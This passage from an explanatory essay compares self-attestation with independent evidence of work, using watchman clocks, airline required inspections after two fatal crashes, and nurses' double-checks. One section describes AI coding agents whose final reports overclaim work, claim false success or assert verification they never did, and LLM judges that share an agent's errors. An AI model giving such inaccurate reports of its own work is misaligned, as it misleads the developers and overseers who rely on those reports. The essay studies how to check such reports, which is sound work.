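# Replacing Self-Attestation with Independent Evidence of Work Done

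## What a signature proves and what independent evidence adds

Self-attestation is a record of work supported only by the word of whoever was supposed to do it. Cleaning rotas, inspection checklists and paper logbooks all depend on it, as do the reports that AI systems now write about their own tasks. It is very easy to collect, and a careful worker's entry may be accurate, but a false entry looks the same as a true one. Organizations that want more assurance collect independent evidence, which is a record that whoever did the work did not write and cannot alter unnoticed. This can be a second inspector's report or a machine's output, such as the driving time that electronic logging devices record directly from a truck's engine.

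### One line on a checklist

Operators in a chemical plant fill in a sheet as they make a batch. One line, for example, reads "Scrubber operating", followed by a ticked box, a time and the operator's initials. (A scrubber washes harmful gases out of the exhaust.) If the initials are genuine, the line proves that this operator marked this sheet, but not when, since the operator also wrote the time. It doesn't prove that the scrubber was running either. The operator may have gone to look at it, remembered it running that morning, or filled in the whole column at the end of the shift, and the tick would look the same in each case.

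A signature attaches a person's name to a claim, so an employer or a court can hold that person to it. But the threat of punishment deters false entries only if someone can independently discover that they are false.

A useful test for any record is how different it would look if nobody had done the work. Scientific Update, a training company for industrial chemists, suggests replacing the tick box with a space for the scrubber's temperature, water level or operating pressure. This is an improvement because the operator has to supply a number, and a reader can compare it with the numbers on other sheets and question twenty identical pressures in a row. But the operator still writes the number and can invent it. The entry remains self-attestation unless a gauge sends the pressure to a recorder that the operator cannot change.

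Pencil-whipping means signing off work or checks that were never done or only partly done. *Pencil whipping and the trouble with underwriting* (PropertyCasualty360, 2014), citing Wiktionary, says the term is popular among military personnel and auditors. It refers to someone filling in a form with made-up data so fast that the end of the pencil whips through the air. On a safety checklist, it often shows up as an unbroken column of "safe", which also makes the sheets useless for learning where accidents are likely.

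Ideagen's *Pencil whipping in safety* blames the system before the worker. For someone facing a detailed incident report after a ten-hour shift, the effort of doing it properly is immediate, while the benefit is abstract and distant. Certainty Software's *How to avoid pencil whipping with BBS programs* lists quota pressure, lack of time and weak accountability as causes. In BBS, or behavior-based safety, employees observe one another at work and fill in cards. Both companies sell software for this kind of record, so they have a reason to blame badly designed forms. Their account is still plausible, because employees who must hand in a fixed number of cards a week will probably do so whether or not they made the observations. Ideagen also concedes that pencil-whipping happens in digital systems, as one would expect, since the same person makes the tick on a tablet as on paper.

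Some false entries are honest mistakes. People misremember, check the wrong machine, or assume the equipment is running because they hear a familiar hum. Independent evidence helps with these mistakes as much as with lies, and it can clear a worker wrongly accused of skipping the job.

### Presence, performance and result

Independent evidence can support quite different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Suppose a landlord sends a plumber to fix a tenant's dripping tap.

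A camera at the front door records the plumber arriving at ten and leaving at half past. This is evidence of presence. It proves that someone was there but not that they did the work, since the plumber may have spent the half hour on the phone.

Suppose instead that the tenant watched the plumber take the tap apart and fit a new washer. The landlord now has evidence of performance, meaning proof that someone carried out the steps. The tap may still drip if the washer wasn't the cause.

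Evidence of result proves that the thing is now in the right state. Here it comes from turning the tap on and off and watching the spout for a while.

The best kind of evidence depends on the job. Evidence of result works well for a tap repair, although a dry spout may only mean that someone has closed the valve under the sink. Other jobs leave no result to look at. A sound bolt looks the same whether or not an inspector has examined it, and a warehouse where nothing happened overnight looks the same whether the guard patrolled or slept. In such jobs the worker is there for the rare occasion when something is wrong, and the rest of the time only evidence of presence or performance can distinguish a diligent worker from an absent one.

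### Four questions to put to a record

To judge how far to trust a record, it helps to ask not only what it could show but also who makes it, who can edit it, who keeps it, and who pays or employs the checker.

The operator who fills in the batch sheet can also change it later without anyone noticing, because a tick entered at six in the evening looks the same as one entered at nine in the morning. People make mistakes, so they need to be able to correct the record, but each change should leave a mark that others can see.

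Custody matters because whoever holds a record can lose it. The plant keeps the batch sheets, and after a gas leak it might have the most to fear from them.

It matters who pays the person who compares the record with the work. A supervisor who countersigns the sheet is paid by the same plant as the operator and has the same delivery date to meet, so an answer of "not done" causes problems for both of them. And if the supervisor signs at a desk after looking only at the sheet, the second signature adds very little, because the supervisor has seen only that the box is ticked.

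### The watchman's clock

Factory owners faced this problem early with night watchmen, because an owner at home could not tell whether the watchman had walked the building every hour or slept. In the early nineteenth century, some owners installed a "tell-tale", a clock in a room closed to the watchman, with a string on his route for him to pull once an hour. Others had a clock with a pin or lever that the watchman worked directly.

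Watchmen found ways around such devices. Scientific American's *Register for Clocks* (1852) said that an "unfaithful officer" could tamper with the instruments then in general use. It described a new register whose ratchet stopped a watchman who had missed a half-hour from moving the dial forward two places at the next visit. Even so, a single fixed register could show only that the watchman had been at the one spot where he had to work it.

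Portable clocks reversed this arrangement, so that the watchman carried the clock and the keys stayed in place. In the patent *Improvement in watchmen's time-checks*, Meyer (1871) described keys secured in the rooms of the beat and a clock whose case only the superintendent or proprietor could unlock. Inside the case, the clockwork turned a paper dial printed with the hours. In each room, the watchman put that room's key into the clock and turned it. The key pressed the paper against an engraved die, which left the room's mark on the dial at the position for that time. The superintendent could later open the case and see which rooms the watchman had visited and when.

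In Meyer's design, the engraved characters sat inside the clock, and the key only had to push the paper down in the right place. In *Watchman's clock*, Newman (1901) moved the characters onto the keys. Each key carried one raised character and the clock held the matching hollows, so turning the key embossed the paper. A chain held each key at its station. Newman argued that a "dishonest watchman" would find it practically impossible to copy such a set of keys or make a working substitute.

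The lock mattered as much as the keys. *Watchman's time-recorder* (1886) describes a dial kept inside a case so that the watchman could not tamper with it "without being detected". Clocks by Detex, later the largest American maker, also punctured the paper whenever anyone opened or closed the cover, so an extra opening left extra holes even if the person had the key to the cover.

A mark on the dial for station 4 at ten past two shows only that key 4 was turned in that clock when the clock read ten past two. Haselton, in *The J.E. Buerk watchclock, I.D. 383*, a collector's history, says the record's value depends on how surely a reader can tell both where the watchman was and when. To infer that from the mark, the reader has to assume that the key was at its station, that the clock was right and that the right watchman was carrying the clock.

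Guards violated these assumptions. On the Museum of Technology's page *Night-Watchman Tour Clock, 1950's*, a former guard recalls a colleague who took a screwdriver on the first round of the night and collected all the keys. The colleague then sat in the security office, turned each key at a suitable time, and put the keys back on the last round. The dies, lock and clockwork all worked as designed, but the clock recorded rounds that nobody had walked.

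Hausburg (1914), in another patent named *Watchman's clock*, worried that two watchmen with clocks of the same type could conspire to have one of them carry both clocks around a single route, leaving the other route unguarded. Hausburg put a small pin inside each clock, in a different position from one clock to the next, so that only the clock's own keys would turn. Erisman and Smith (1941), in a third *Watchman's clock*, complained that watchmen frequently abused portable clocks until they stopped working, which gave the watchmen an excuse for an incomplete record. Erisman and Smith proposed bolting a clock to the wall at every station, where it would print through a carbon-lined envelope onto a card sealed inside.

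If nobody cheated, the dial was good evidence that the watchman had been present, but of nothing more. An owner pays a watchman to notice smoke or a forced window, but a watchman who noticed neither could still leave a perfect set of marks. Erisman and Smith promised "irrefutable evidence" that the watchman had attended to the job, but their card could show only that somebody had wound the clock at each station.

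It was weaker still as evidence that the building was safe. Another former guard on the museum's page had to visit the points in numerical order, so anyone watching could learn the route and work out when the guard would return. Break-ins continued, and the guard began to vary the order. By this account, break-ins then fell steeply, but management wanted to know why the guard was not patrolling "properly". This is one person's memory and estimate, and it may flatter the teller. Still, it is plausible that managers who judge the work by the record can end up favoring a tidy record over a better patrol.

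On the four questions, the clock still does much better than a signed sheet. The watchman triggered each mark but could not choose its time or reach the paper to edit it. The superintendent kept the dials. The checker was the owner or someone on the owner's staff, who presumably wanted to know about a sleeping watchman. According to Hausburg's patent, however, businesses needed a clock that met the demands of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, to get the lowest fire insurance rates. The insurers thus influenced the design of the evidence, and an owner who wanted to keep a low rate may not have been eager to find gaps in the dial.

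### AI agents and their final messages

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. The model only produces text, and a tool call is text in a fixed format that requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and returns the result for the model to read before it writes the next step. This often happens in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the agent can reach. When the agent stops, it writes a final message to the user about what it did, such as which files it changed and which tests passed. The model generates that message in the same way as the rest of its text. Unless somebody has added a check, nothing compares the message with the earlier tool calls, so it is self-attestation, like the ticked box.

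People rely heavily on these messages. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, and that an agent resuming the work in a fresh session depends on records of what was done before. In one conversation they studied, a user had asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it described, but the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run, because each block began with a comment.

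Software can provide better evidence by recording its own activity, with little overhead. A tool-call trace is the harness's record of every tool call an agent made and what each call returned. A sandbox log is the isolated computer's record of its commands, files and connections. Both are mainly evidence of performance. Evidence of result requires a state check, a direct look at the file, database or service to see whether the claimed change is there. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. A state check is needed even when the log is accurate. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, warns that a completed log entry does not show that the workspace reached the intended state.

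Two kinds of false report need separate names. An overclaim is a final report of work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. A false success is a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts, as in the database repair. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) emphasizes that its definition of overclaiming requires no inference about intent. This makes overclaiming easier to establish than pencil-whipping, where an accusation usually depends on what the person knew.

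An agent can also say it has checked its own work when it hasn't. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running the finished program or querying the service as verification, but not writing "looks correct" or declaring the task complete.

The alternative is for a verifier (a person, program or model other than the worker) to judge whether a claimed result is correct. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. A separate model is not necessarily well informed, and Yang and colleagues note that LLM judges can rely on surface signals such as confident closing language. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies shared information as the central difficulty, since a verifier often has only the information the worker had. It recommends that any claim of verification state what the verifier checked and where, separately from how confident the verifier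 is.

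## A second inspector for critical aircraft maintenance

Since the 1960s, US airlines have been legally required to have a second person check any maintenance task where a mistake could endanger a flight. The mechanic's signature isn't enough, and a separately authorized inspector must examine the work before the aircraft flies. Such a task is called a required inspection item (RII). *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2012), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for airlines, traces the system to a 1964 rule. The FAA wrote the rule after accident investigations and its own surveillance revealed weak maintenance programs at some carriers.

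Aircraft maintenance needs a second observer partly because the evidence soon disappears. A mechanic tightens a nut, wires it in place and closes a panel over it, which hides the work. The guide describes maintenance actions as "intangible or abstract after the fact" and notes that reading the records is often the only direct way to establish that someone did the work. Deliberately falsifying those records is a federal crime.

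### From the list to the stamp

The current rules for large scheduled airlines are in *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Many smaller commuter and charter operators work under nearly identical rules in a different part of the code.

The airline starts by listing the tasks that need a required inspection. Under section 121.369, the list in its maintenance manual must include at least those that could endanger the aircraft if someone did them badly or fitted the wrong parts. The manual must also state how to inspect each item, what counts as acceptable, and which job titles may inspect it. The FAA warns airlines that they won't find required inspection items in a manufacturer's manual and will have to develop their own.

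How the airline words an entry affects what evidence the inspection yields. In AviationPros' *Required Inspections and Work Turnover* (2010), Vern Berry, a maintenance consultant, gives two samples that regulators might accept. One is just "Engine change, installation and rigging". The other, for fitting a propeller, requires the inspector to verify that the nut is properly threaded, watch the mechanic torque it, write down the wrench's serial number and calibration, and check that safety wire of a stated thickness holds the nut. Berry prefers the propeller entry. An inspector could sign the engine entry after a glance, but can't honestly complete the propeller entry without watching the work, so it yields evidence of performance (the torque) as well as of result (the wired nut).

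Section 121.371 limits who may do a required inspection. An inspector needs the right certificate, training and qualifications, and the airline's authorization for that particular inspection. The airline keeps a list of authorized inspectors by name and gives each of them written limits on what they may sign for. A quality inspector who isn't on the list may not do a required inspection. Someone from outside the quality department can be on it, as AviationPros explains, but must be under the control of the inspection unit during the inspection.

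Nobody may perform a required inspection of work that they did themselves. The rule rightly makes no exception for honest or senior mechanics, because it mainly guards against mistakes that the person can't see. A mechanic who has misread the manual will check the job against the same misreading and find it correct.

If the inspector rejects the work, the mechanic has to fix it and an inspector has to check it again, a step the trade calls "buy-back". Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector, so a foreman with a late aircraft cannot. The FAA tells airlines to give these items the same weight even when an inspection disrupts the flight schedule or falls due at an awkward time or place.

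Section 121.365 requires inspection and maintenance to be separate below the level at which one person is responsible for both. According to the FAA's *Issuance of Revised Notice Superseding N 8900.608* (2022), agency guidance places that level at the director of maintenance, with the chief inspector underneath. Some FAA offices objected to the passage, and the agency said it would look for clearer wording. As it stands, the guidance protects an inspector's decision to reject work from the mechanic's foreman, but not from the director of maintenance, whose department has to get the aircraft out of the hangar.

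The inspector's independence is limited because the airline, or its contractor, pays both the inspector and the mechanic and keeps both their records. The inspector's stamp is independent evidence about the mechanic's work, but it is self-attestation about the inspection, and an inspector can also sign for a check that was never done.

### Continental Express 2574

On September 11, 1991, a Continental Express turboprop broke up in the air and fell into a cornfield near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the top row of 47 screws was missing from the left front edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the top of the tail (*Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup*, 1992).

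The airline had scheduled new deice boots for the night before. These are strips bonded to the front edges of the stabilizer. To replace one, mechanics have to unscrew the whole edge and take it down to a bench. Two mechanics on the evening shift began on the right side. An inspector volunteered to help, climbed onto the tail, and took out the top screws on the right side and then on the left. The left edge stayed in place because its bottom screws were still in. The top of the tail was about 20 feet up, and nobody on the ground could see the empty holes.

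Then the shift changed, and a supervisor told the incoming night supervisor that work on the left side hadn't started. The night shift therefore replaced only the right boot and sent the left one back to stock. The mechanics finished the right side outside the hangar, in the dark. The aircraft flew to Laredo the next morning without incident. On the way back, as it descended at a speed within its limits, the force of the air tore off the left edge. The tail could no longer hold the nose up, and the aircraft pitched down so violently that it broke apart.

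There were several chances to pass on the information. The work cards were in a package for the night shift, so the evening supervisor hadn't handed them out, and the mechanics never noted on them what they had begun. The evening inspector wrote on the inspectors' turnover sheet that he had "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots", but the incoming inspector had arrived early and already read the sheet. The evening inspector also said he had left the screws in a bag on the lift. One night-shift mechanic remembered seeing a bag but ended up working on a different job.

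Independence failed here in two places, and neither was the obvious one of a man approving his own work.

One was the list of required inspection items (RIIs) in the airline's manual, which included "Stabilizers." Somebody had also circled "Yes" for RII on the work cards for the boots. The airline's managers and inspectors still maintained that replacing a boot was not an RII, because the boot and the edge formed a separate, non-structural assembly. Embraer, the manufacturer, answered that the assembly was plainly part of the stabilizer. The NTSB accepted that a boot alone would not qualify, but concluded that the airline should have treated the whole procedure as an RII because nobody can replace a boot without removing the edge. A night-shift inspector did sign for the completed right side, but had made only a cursory walk around the tail, believing that the job wasn't an RII.

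The argument was possible because the entry was a single word. The NTSB asked the FAA to work with airlines and manufacturers on more specific lists. In its 2012 guide, the FAA calls it inappropriate to designate entire systems.

A proper required inspection might not have saved the aircraft. The night shift thought that nobody had touched the left side, and an inspector who examined only the right would have found the work sound and approved it. A night-shift inspector did go up to the top of the tail to help install and inspect deice lines on the right, and he didn't notice the missing screws in the dark. A second inspection covers only work that somebody knows has begun, which is presumably why the rules also require procedures for jobs interrupted by a shift change.

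The other failure was that the inspector joined in the work. He never signed off his own work, so he didn't break the ban on self-inspection. But the NTSB regarded him as the shift's "second set of eyes", and he couldn't fill that role once he was acting as another mechanic. After that, only the inspector on the next shift could have checked the work independently. That inspector had no stake in it, but didn't know there was anything to inspect on the left side.

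Most board members named the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures as the cause, and management's failure to enforce them as a contributing factor. John Lauber dissented, arguing that the stated cause should include senior management. Investigators had found two earlier jobs on the same aircraft, by different employees, that also departed from procedure, and Lauber took this as a sign that the airline normally worked this way. His reading seems better, because when mechanics, supervisors and inspectors on two shifts all skip the handover rules on one night, they have probably done so before.

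### Air Midwest 5481

On January 8, 2003, a 19-seat Beech 1900D took off from Charlotte, North Carolina, pitched up steeply, stalled and hit a hangar. All 21 people aboard died. The pilots had pushed the controls forward as hard as they could, but the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, could move down only about 7 degrees instead of the specified 14 to 15. NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) traces the restriction to maintenance in Huntington, West Virginia, two nights earlier. The aircraft was also loaded with too much weight toward the tail. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, which is why the aircraft had completed nine flights after the maintenance.

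The mechanic who adjusted the elevator cables had rigged flight controls on other aircraft types but never on a Beech 1900D. The inspector on duty was training him on the job. When the mechanic found the cable tension too low, he and the inspector discussed which parts of the procedure they could skip. The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting tension, so the mechanic should have gone through the full rigging sequence, but he skipped nine steps that applied.

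One of those steps, calibrating the sensor that sends pitch control data to the flight data recorder, would probably have exposed the error. It required setting the elevator to eight positions and noting the reading at each. The first was 14 degrees down, which the elevator could no longer reach. The mechanic thought the calibration was unnecessary, and the inspector thought the aircraft had no recorder, although one was in plain view in the cargo compartment.

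During the adjustment, the inspector left to train another mechanic and examine an engine. He came back for the final check, moved the elevator by hand, judged its travel to be within limits, and stamped the record. According to the record, one person had done the work and an authorized second person had inspected it.

That also satisfied the wording of the law, since the inspector hadn't adjusted the cables. The FAA investigated him and found no violation. But he had helped decide how to do the job, so at the final check he was assessing the results of his own decision. If he thought the steps didn't matter when he agreed to skip them, he had no reason to question their absence an hour later. Unlike at Continental Express, the second inspection did take place, but the inspector had the same mistaken idea as the mechanic.

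The NTSB concluded that an inspector who trains someone on a required inspection item and then inspects that task compromises the independence of the inspection, and it asked the FAA to prohibit this. Air Midwest's manual already made the foreman responsible for ensuring that someone other than the inspector did the training. But inspectors did most of it, and the airline's site manager knew because he reviewed the training records every day. By 2010, AviationPros was listing people who had given training on a job among those barred from inspecting it. As of August 2026, section 121.371(c) still excluded only the person who "performed the item of work", so the wider ban presumably comes from FAA guidance or the airlines' own manuals.

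Staffing made things worse. The inspector was a backup covering for the usual one, and he had never before trained two mechanics while on inspection duty. The airline had contracted out the work, and none of the seven maintenance workers there that night were its employees. The NTSB wanted airlines to have their own people present for a substantial share of such work.

Its other remedy was to measure how far the elevator moves. One mechanic pushes the control wheel fully forward and pulls it fully back while a colleague at the height of the tail takes the measurement. The Huntington mechanic had moved the controls through their range from the cockpit, but nobody was at the tail to watch. The measurement checks the result of the work and depends much less on who does it. Even an inspector who had agreed to every skipped step would have read about 7 degrees where the manual called for 14. The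 manufacturer added such a check to the procedure a month after the crash.

European rules treat independence somewhat differently from American ones. According to the NTSB, a working group of the Joint Aviation Authorities, then an association of European regulators, proposed in 2001 that maintenance organizations consider duplicate inspections, and the association added the group's proposals to its maintenance rules in September 2003. The European Union now requires a method of catching errors after any critical maintenance task, meaning one where a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The usual method is an independent inspection by a qualified person who neither did nor supervised the task. The Huntington inspector would arguably have been ineligible, since he was supervising a trainee. EU guidance is more lenient when unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available,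 because it lets that person reinspect their own work. The American rule forbids this for a required inspection item.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a mechanic and an inspector each have probability p of overlooking a given fault in a finished job. If their misses are independent, both overlook it with probability p². At p = 0.1, the second check reduces the share of faults missed from one in ten to one in a hundred.

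Their misses usually do have something to do with each other. To account for this, let X be 1 if the mechanic misses the fault and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the inspector. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product XY is 1 only when both miss, so the chance of a double miss is the average of XY, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the variance, so

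P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 this gives:

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Faults that both miss | Share of the mechanic's misses that the inspector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.5, more than five times as many faults go undetected as under full independence, although each person is as careful as before. An inspector who finds nine in ten faults when working alone now finds fewer than half of the faults the mechanic missed.

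Anything the two people share can raise ρ. At Huntington, they shared a belief about which steps were optional. An ambiguous manual, a badly lit hangar, or a fault that is hard to see can also raise ρ, and changing the inspector doesn't help much in these cases. Section 121.371(c) removes only the most extreme case, in which the same person does both checks. The formula also applies to two nurses who check the same medicine, or to an LLM judge that shares the agent's errors.

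A second check can do harm if it makes people careless. Suppose the mechanic and the inspector each rely on the other, so that p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for both. At ρ = 0.5, 12% of faults then get past both of them, compared with 10% for one careful person working alone. These numbers are only illustrations.

To use the formula with real numbers, we would need to know how often required inspections catch faults that mechanics have missed. The FAA's guide, its notice and the two accident reports don't give this rate. Accident reports would be a poor source anyway, since they start from faults that got through. An airline could count the jobs its inspectors reject, but it still wouldn't know how many faults both the mechanic and the inspector had missed. One way to find out would be to plant known faults on a training aircraft and count how many each person finds.

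### When the second inspection exists only on paper

In 2018, FAA specialists reviewed a sample of airline maintenance programs. The FAA reported that many manuals contained general policy on required inspections but lacked well-defined procedures and controls. It blamed this partly on its own subjective guidance, its poor training of FAA inspectors, and its standard audit questions, which didn't cover all the requirements.

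Progress on correcting this was slow. In January 2022 the agency told its inspectors to evaluate the airlines' procedures and have any deficiencies corrected within six months. It withdrew the deadline in June after its own offices complained about the burden on themselves and the airlines. More than thirty years after Eagle Lake, vague manual entries were still a common weakness.

Continental Express already had a manual whose procedures the NTSB judged adequate, so better manuals wouldn't be enough. The workload of the FAA inspector responsible for the airline left little time for hangar visits. Hangar staff recalled seeing FAA people from a couple of times a month to once in six or seven months, and one supervisor said the visits came with about a day's notice. Shortly after the crash, an FAA team inspected the maintenance program and found very few safety deficiencies, and none in the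 shift handovers. The NTSB recommended unannounced spot checks and more direct observation of the work, since paperwork could look complete regardless of what work had been done that night.

Aircraft factories face the same choice about how many second inspections to keep. They work under manufacturing rules, so the RII system does not apply to them, but they have also relied on inspectors to check mechanics' work. In 2019 Boeing told its machinists' union that it planned to cut roughly 900 quality inspector jobs over two years. The company argued that better tools and more reliable processes had made many of the second checks unnecessary. That can be true of a particular step, since a wrench that records the torque it applies may provide better evidence than a tired inspector. But the company has to make that argument for each inspection it drops, because a step with no such tool would again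 depend on the mechanic's self-attestation.

In April 2024 Boeing told the FAA that it might not have completed required inspections on some 787s. The inspections check for adequate electrical bonding and grounding where the wings join the body, which protects the aircraft against lightning and static electricity. The FAA began investigating whether Boeing had done the inspections and whether employees had falsified records. Scott Stocker, who led the 787 program, told staff that several people had recorded a required test as complete without performing it. Boeing said its engineers saw no immediate risk to flight safety, and it began reinspecting the 787s still in production.

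According to Stocker, the falsification came to light because a worker saw what looked like an irregularity in the test and told a manager, who passed it on. The records showed a completed test. The falsification should not be attributed to the 2019 cuts, because Boeing assembled the 787 in South Carolina, where the union it had notified did not represent the workforce, and a test can be falsified even in a factory with plenty of inspectors.

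## Two nurses checking one medicine

Before giving certain medicines, a hospital nurse must have a second nurse check them, and both must sign. This check resembles an airline's required inspection, but it happens many times a day on an ordinary ward, so researchers have been able to watch nurses at work and record what the second one did before signing.

### What the second nurse should verify

Hospitals largely write their own rules on which medicines two nurses must check. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, compared the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. All 82 required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where the second nurse also guards against theft. Just over three-quarters required one for any medicine given to a child, for doses that need a complex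 calculation, and for intravenous medicines, while 59% required one for chemotherapy. Halligan and colleagues suspect that hospitals expanded these lists in response to accidents, for example by adding intravenous fluids after making a mistake with them.

Both nurses should confirm the "five rights", meaning the right patient, medicine, dose, time and route. Each should also do any arithmetic the dose needs and check the settings of any pump that delivers the medicine.

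A check is independent if the second nurse does all this without knowing what the first one found, and primed if the first nurse gives away some of the answer. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organization, describes a primed check in which a nurse holds up a syringe, says that it contains 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects to see 5 units and is more likely to see them. Of the English policies, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. Many nurses and doctors may not want an independent check. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together.

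### A missing division by 24

In July 2006 a 43-year-old woman came to a Canadian cancer clinic for fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. The doctor had ordered 5250 mg over four days, through a portable pump that she would take home. The pump needed a rate in milliliters per hour, and the order didn't give one, so the nurse had to work it out from the concentration in the bag, 45.57 mg per milliliter:

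5250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 1.2 mL per hour

ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) describes what happened instead. The nurse, who was new to the unit and had never set up a four-day infusion, left out the 24:

5250 ÷ 4 ÷ 45.57 = 28.8

That is the volume for a whole day. The pharmacy's label showed the daily rate first, with the hourly rate after it in parentheses, so the nurse found 28.8 on the label and took it as confirmation. A second nurse, who was on the way to another task, couldn't find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper, and approved the setting. The bag was empty about four hours later, and the patient died on August 22.

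Both nurses had signed a record of the total dose, 5250 mg, which was correct. The mistake was in the rate, which wasn't on the form, so neither nurse had signed for it.

ISMP Canada judged that the check was "not truly independent". The second nurse did attempt the calculation, but the pump was already set to 28.8. The check would have been even weaker if the first nurse had shown the second the calculation and asked whether 28.8 was right. The second nurse would have entered 5250, 4 and 45.57, got 28.8, found 28.8 on the label and signed, with nothing to prompt the missing division by 24.

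In an independent check, the second nurse would have started from the order and the bag and written down a rate before seeing the first nurse's. For example, dividing 5250 mg by the 96 hours in four days gives 54.7 mg per hour, and dividing that by the concentration gives 1.2 mL per hour. The two nurses' rates would have differed, and they would have had to find out why. A similar comparison had already caught a different error with the same order. A pharmacist had miscalculated, and a technician noticed because the pharmacist's volume didn't match the one the computer had worked out separately.

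Even independent checks would have relied on the same misleading label. When the investigators asked five people at another cancer center to program the same pump from that label, one entered 28.8. An assistant playing the second nurse asked whether that was right, and the participant said it was. Two nurses working separately can both misread one label, and a shared cause like this raises the correlation in the two-checker formula. The clinic removed the daily rate from its labels. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) reports that the provincial cancer board also decided to switch fluorouracil to elastomeric pumps, which deliver at a controlled rate without this programming, until electronic pumps with better safeguards became available.

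### What observers saw in Sydney

The most detailed count of what nurses do comes from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5140 doses to 1523 patients. The observers recorded each medicine, its dose and how the nurse gave it, and whether any double-check was independent, primed or incomplete. They couldn't see the patients' charts. Later, a reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observations with the charts and counted the errors.

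Hospital policy required a double-check for 3563 of the doses. Nurses completed the check for 93.5% of them, but it was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 3296, one nurse had told the other at least part of the answer. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Nurses shared answers even though the policy specifically prohibited sharing details beforehand and included a flow chart of who does what. The nurses knew that someone was watching, so everyday practice was probably no better.

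There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing, and many such departures do no harm. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Independent checking was too rare to analyze separately.

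When policy left the choice to the nurse, nurses asked for a second check on 416 of 1577 doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 with the check and 37 without. All but seven of these checks were primed too, so priming can't be the whole reason the compulsory checks achieved so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Perhaps a nurse who asks because of a real doubt gets a more attentive check than one who asks because the rules require it. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

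Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, the checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Two signatures on a chart in Sydney were therefore good evidence that a second nurse had been there, but very poor evidence that anyone had repeated the work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip these checks or how to improve compliance. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. They also warn that researchers often measure compliance by whether someone documented the check, which would miss the checks that observers in Sydney saw nurses sign for without repeating the work.

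### Whether a second nurse catches more errors

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) searched for all the quantitative evidence, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to less than half the odds of an error. Another reported only how often nurses complied. They double-checked the dose calculation just 30% of the time, although compliance with most other steps was above 90%.

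The third was a simulation in which researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that required a double-check or one that didn't. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% in the other group. All of the double-check pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The groups were small, and the drug that required a double-check was insulin while the other was a sedative, so nurses may simply have been more careful with insulin.

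Several of the weaker studies relied on self-attestation. In an Australian trial of 129,234 doses, wards had 2.1 errors per 1000 doses when two nurses checked and 3.0 when one did, but some types of error counted only if staff reported them. In an insulin trial, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group, so any errors the nurses didn't report would have made double-checking look better than it was. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

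A randomized simulation trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, finally tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs during two-hour sessions. Sometimes one nurse checked a medicine alone, and sometimes both checked it independently. The researchers planted errors, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

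| Nurses | Errors found, one nurse | Errors found, independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

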